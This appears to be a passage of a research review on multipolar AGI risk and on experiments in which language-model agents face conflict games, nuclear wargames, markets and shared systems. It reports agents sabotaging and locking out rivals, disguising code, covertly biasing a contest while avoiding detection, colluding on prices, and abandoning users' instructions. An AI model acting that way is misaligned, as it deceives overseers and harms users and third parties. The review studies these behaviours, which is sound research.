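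If each of twenty AGIs has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, independently of the others, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. But developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all twenty are aligned or none are, and the chance of having an aligned advocate is only 10 per cent. The argument is therefore stronger if the AGIs come from developers who use different approaches to alignment.

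An advocate for humanity also has to survive. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a coalition of twenty almost equal agents isn't stable, and the fifteen weakest eliminate the other five. If two of the twenty are aligned and strength is unrelated to values, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one aligned agent survives. A single aligned survivor would have only about a fifteenth of the total power, so it couldn't protect humanity by force. It might still be able to bargain for Earth, which is a tiny part of what the AGIs could eventually share.

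Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main caveat is that several AGIs might fight a long and destructive war, in which humans would die even if no AGI wanted to harm them. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving with a single AGI, a 50 per cent chance with several AGIs at peace, and no chance in a lasting war. Several AGIs are then safer than one if the chance of such a war is below 80 per cent. If people have only a 15 per cent chance of surviving with several AGIs at peace, the chance of war has to be below one third. They accept that a single AGI could be the safer gamble if lasting war is likely enough.

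*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also favours spreading power among several AIs, but lists another danger, that many parties could gain access to biological or cyber weapons capable of threatening civilisation. If twenty parties had such weapons and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. A balance of power would reduce this risk only if the parties feared retaliation and could tell who had attacked.

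People may not get to choose between these outcomes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting the first AGI to disable its rivals. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several AIs are more likely to share power, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time and materials to build, and no leading developer is far ahead of the others. If Millidge is right, people will have to deal with the dangers of war and widely available weapons, even if a single aligned AGI would have been safer.

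## How current AI agents behave in conflict experiments

If several powerful AIs end up sharing the world, much will depend on whether they hold back or attack. Today's AI agents are much weaker, but researchers already give them that choice in games. Most of these agents are language models that read a description of a situation and reply with a move. They can also write their reasons first. Those reasons are useful evidence, but a model writes them because the prompt asks for them, and they may not be what led to the move.

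### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games between copies of the same model. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked each period's outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents didn't know how many periods there would be, but games without an attack stopped after ten.

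Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents there were exactly ten periods, or letting them send each other public messages. Four models played 20 games under each set of rules. The table shows how often at least one agent attacked.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
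| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered as much as the rules. Two copies of Sonnet never fought unless they knew when the game would end, while two copies of GPT-5 nearly always fought. Each pairing played only 20 games under each set of rules, so small differences, such as GPT-5's fall from 95 to 90 per cent (a single game), mean little.

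About 49 per cent of agents attacked in the basic two-agent games, compared with 62 per cent when there were three. A third agent could therefore lead to more wars both because one more agent might attack and because each agent was more aggressive. In half of the three-agent wars, all three attacked at once.

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything. Agents that got through the first period without a war almost always stayed at peace to the end.

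Chupilkin credits the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, and some agents did try to build trust. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that an agent should announce any attack one period ahead. But the number of first-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when messages were allowed, even though agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period. Most of the effect must therefore come from agents knowing that messages were possible, or from the different wording of the prompt.

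Some agents gave reasons that sound like fear of a surprise attack. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the reasons in the basic game as precautionary or preemptive and 51 per cent as attempts to cooperate in a game of unknown length. These figures understate how common precaution was among the agents, because a peaceful game produced reasons for ten periods and most wars produced them for only one.

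The games also can't separate fear from greed, since either motive can lead a player to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Simunovic and colleagues separated the two in people by letting only one player attack. A version in which one model couldn't attack would do the same for AI agents.

It is hard to tell even whether the attackers made a mistake, because the prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over time. Suppose they do, and that in each period an agent gets 3 for attacking a peaceful rival and 0 if it stays peaceful and is attacked. Each agent gets 2.5 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. An agent that expects ten peaceful periods if the first is peaceful should then attack only if it is about 96 per cent sure that its rival will. An agent that cares only about the current period should always attack.

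The models often used an argument called backward induction when the game had a known length of ten periods. Attacking is the better choice in the tenth period because nothing comes after it. If both agents will attack in the tenth period, neither can reward restraint in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational strategy.

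The standard argument assumes that the game continues after an attack, but here an attack ended it. With the payoffs above, an agent that attacks a peaceful rival in the ninth period gets 3. If it waits until the tenth, it gets 2.5 and then 1, for a total of 3.5. Two agents that expect restraint from each other can therefore keep the peace until the last period. If a peaceful period were worth only 1.5, they couldn't. The prompt didn't specify which case applied, yet 60 of the 80 games with a known end went to war in the first period. The models may have applied the standard argument without checking whether it fit this game.

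### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Chupilkin's agents could only attack or do nothing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to work out that they were in a conflict. The company's Frontier Red Team told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. All three could control the machine that ran the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. The team ran the test 120 times for each model and watched the agents for four hours each time.

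Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, although each agent was only following its instructions. The agents sabotaged one another and protected their own work by shutting rivals out of the machine, stopping rivals' programs and disguising their own code. States misread their rivals' motives in the same way in Jervis's security dilemma.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a solution. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed the harmful code they had written and asked a human to step in.

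Even with Mythos 5, peace sometimes came only after an attack had succeeded. In some runs, one agent locked out the others and then restored their access. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly and aren't always better at coordinating. A late truce is good enough when the damage can be undone, but would be worth much less if the first attack destroyed the losers.

Still, it is encouraging that the winner gave back control, because the balance of power didn't require it. The most likely cause is something the model learned in training.

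In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a contest. They agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure how well each version performed, and keep the best. This resembles the simulated war that Clifton describes. The agents came up with the contest themselves, and the losers accepted the result although nothing bound them to it.

The agents' interests still conflicted during the contest. The agent working in the language Rust proposed an objective test partly because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. Torges had warned of such bargaining over the rules. Here, the bias was small enough for the other agents to accept the result.

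Peace also meant that the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for. An agent that will drop its instructions to reach a truce is easier for others to coexist with, but its user may be unhappy with the result. If developers respond by training agents to pursue their users' goals more stubbornly, truces could become rarer.

These agents had advantages that powerful rivals might lack. They were copies of one model, they could appeal to a human with authority over all of them, and they lost little by giving up. An agent assigned to rewrite a program in Rust may not mind much if the program ends up in another language, but an AI that wants chips for its own purposes might be much less willing to give them up.

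### Collusion and shared mistakes

Agents with competing goals can also cooperate too readily. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price, resold it and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, competition should push the price down almost to cost. If the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 14, a seller that drops to 13.99 takes all the customers, and the others then have to undercut it.

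When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This kept the peace between rivals, but their customers would have paid higher prices. It is a small example of the kind of deal Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make at humanity's expense.

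In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Programs that check each other's code can avoid this, but copies that merely think alike may all find the same opportunity to cheat and take it.

Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity also flooded it with requests, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, a result no agent was trying to produce. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in the experiments, because they will have different histories and many will run on different models.

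Anthropic also tested how well agents handle false reports, which bears on how well they can judge what a rival tells them. An agent had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Newer models may therefore be harder to bluff, at least when they can check one report against another. They may not be able to do this when a rival lies about its own strength, because the rival may be the only source of that information.

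### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both agents assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. If an agent chose a nuclear option, there was a small chance that an accident would make the action more extreme, and only that agent knew it was an accident.

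At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes on the other's cities. The King's College London press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games, but the paper gives that figure for actual use.

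| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because it doesn't separate deliberate choices from accidents. Full nuclear war occurred three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war deliberately.

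Eight of the options involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked any of them. The most peaceful move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The rules of the game explain part of this. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats of strategic strikes had little effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a state that used one made its own later threats more effective. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and every game had a winner, so there was no settlement that both agents would have preferred to fighting. The games therefore can't show whether agents would find such a settlement when one exists.

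The prompts also pushed the models toward attacking. In the scenario where Gemini chose full nuclear war, both states read that the enemy was about to launch a massive attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failure to act first meant certain destruction. An agent that believes this should attack, so the scenario tests whether a model will act on an argument for striking first when the prompt supplies it, not whether the model would come to fear an attack on its own. Even with these prompts, Claude chose to de-escalate in one of the games, writing that each side might be mistaking the other's defences for preparations to attack.

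Some agents were more aggressive when the game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When the prompt set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn while Gemini was still predicting a conventional attack. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. But Chupilkin's agents also became more aggressive if they were told when the game would end.

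These results affect how far one AI can trust another's record. GPT-5.2's restraint was a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose. Claude kept its word 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of the time in the middle of the escalation range, it went further than it had announced. Small acts of cooperation also prove little in Kydd's model, because an agent's behaviour when little is at stake doesn't show what it will do when the stakes are higher.

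Two of the seven scenarios described one state as a rising power and the other as a declining one. Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted in every game that used these scenarios. But neither state was actually due to grow or decline. The models had the same forces as in the other scenarios, and the rising power's prompt included a warning that its chance might not come again. Although the arguments resemble those for preventive war, the models may have repeated a familiar story about rising powers instead of working out what a shift would mean for them.

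Some pairs kept the peace. In one scenario with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini had a nuclear crisis in the same scenario within 16 turns. But with only 21 games, it is hard to know how much of the difference between pairs is due to chance.

### Changing an agent's power or goals

The theory predicts that an agent's demands should depend on its power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested a similar idea in trades between a buyer and a seller. It gave some agents plenty of time and a good alternative if the talks failed, and gave others a tight schedule and a poor alternative. An agent with a good alternative can hold out, like an agent that would probably win a fight.

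The models mostly didn't bargain according to how strong their position was. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, which could be a sensible way to look strong. But models also tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, which is harder to justify. Many deals ended at the edge of the range that both sides could accept. One small model, GPT-4.1-nano, got the highest possible price as seller in four of six scenarios. These models are old, and newer ones may bargain better. But if powerful AIs still bargained this way, one in a weak position might refuse a deal that was better for it than fighting.

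Unequal power can also undermine cooperation that works between equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, and the researchers varied who moved first and how much each agent could take. Cooperation between equal agents didn't carry over to unequal ones, so testing agents only as equals can overestimate how well they'll cooperate when power is unequal. The agents couldn't talk, punish one another or form coalitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker agents could have protected themselves in those ways.

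Differences in what agents want can have a similar effect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied agents whose combined actions set a price, and varied how much more one of two agents valued the good than the other. Both held back and acted alike when the gap was small, but each did what was best for itself when it was large. The shift was sudden, so a pair of agents that cooperates well might stop cooperating after a fairly small change in their goals. Trust also built up gradually over a game and collapsed near the end.

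The clearest example of an agent attacking a future competitor is in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates agents that hunt, cooperate and fight to survive. The researchers told some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction but didn't tell them to attack anyone. In one run with scarce resources, a selfish agent reasoned that another selfish agent was the most dangerous agent there because it would compete with it to reproduce. It attacked that agent, unprovoked, on the second step.

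The victim never fought back. It spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of more cooperative agents, which ignored it, while the attacker kept hitting it. By the fifteenth step, the group had eliminated the attacker, which by then had no possible ally. The attack was preventive, because the attacker expected competition later, not an immediate assault. It was also bad strategy, since the two selfish agents might have protected each other against the larger group. This is a single case, but it illustrates why two agents with the same kind of goal, here each one's own survival, aren't necessarily allies.

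### How much depends on the wording

An agent deciding whether to attack needs to predict what its rival will do, which is difficult if the rival's choices change for trivial reasons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. They asked every question five times, shuffling the possible answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

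In scenarios about escalation, models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate also rose when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

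These rates look far lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because Jensen and colleagues count single decisions, while Payne counts whole games, each with many decisions. In the Jensen study, the model that most often recommended actual nuclear use did so 1.9 per cent of the time. If two agents each had a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn of a 16-turn game, roughly Payne's average length, nuclear weapons would be used in about 45 per cent of games. The difference in counting therefore explains much of the gap, and Payne's rules and prompts may explain the rest.

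Even the language of the prompt can change whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a resource. The rival had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether the state was losing badly, level or winning easily, and ran each version 30 times per language. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and in Japanese.

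| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt in which the state was winning easily. Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up civilian deaths, which the prompt had not mentioned. But the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so even a request to think carefully can change the result.

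Five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most cases regardless of language. Language seems to matter only for models that were already less likely to launch. Claude translated the prompts, which could have introduced differences, but translation doesn't explain the change when the prompt stayed in English.

None of these launches was preemptive, because the rival was nearly helpless and the game was about to end, so the advisers had nothing to fear from waiting. A model that launches when its state is already winning easily is either following the instruction to win in the most literal way or giving no weight to the people it would kill.

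A prompt can also change what an agent expects of its rival. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and other parties in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and this wording also halved the chance of a peaceful settlement. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation almost back to normal. This fits the idea that suspicion leads to conflict, but the wording may also have signaled what kind of story the models were expected to act out.

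### Where the aggression comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players avoided war in a game about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, but they carried out nuclear tests as a show of force. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson had expected them to escalate because AI players had done so in earlier studies.

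The researchers then gave one state, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without the tests. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. League and Dawson suggest that the aggression in earlier studies may come from the objectives in the game rather than from the models.

Each version ran only a few times, so this result is preliminary. The extra weapons were also a modest change, and nothing suggests they gave Red a chance of winning quickly. The bargaining model would predict peace after such a small shift anyway.

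Other researchers blame the training data. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that it contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about how crises end peacefully. League and Dawson saw signs that models were copying their training data in another game, about the Napoleonic wars, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained on many stories about war might reproduce one when its instructions call for a winner.

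If the aggression comes from the agents' objectives, developers could make powerful AIs less aggressive by giving them goals that leave room for compromise. But that wouldn't help with misaligned AIs, whose goals the developers didn't choose. If the aggression comes from the training data, powerful AIs might be aggressive whatever their goals, and copies of one model would share the tendency.

Experiments with assigned goals can't settle how an AI would act on goals of its own. A model playing a president loses nothing when its country is destroyed, so the losses that make peace attractive in the bargaining model exist only as words in a prompt. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when he presented it as a move in a board game. Invented stakes can therefore make models look more ruthless than they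 would be if they believed the consequences were real. Anthropic's agents came closer to a real setting because they worked on an actual computer system. One of them raised the concern that locking out the others might harm real colleagues, though all it stood to lose itself was an assigned task.

Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that wargames between language models provide data about language models, not about human conflict. That is a serious objection to using these wargames to study governments. It matters less for predicting the behavior of AI agents, because the models themselves are the subject. It is harder to generalize from today's models, which take on whatever goal the prompt supplies, to future agents with lasting goals and real power.

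League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying only whether it has an assigned goal and whether it picks its moves from a list. Researchers could use the same method to test the theory of preemption more directly, keeping the story fixed and changing only how much an agent gains by striking first, how much it loses in a fight, or whether its rival can attack. Mifune and colleagues needed hundreds of students to compare different versions of such a game, but with language models, researchers only need to change numbers in the prompt.
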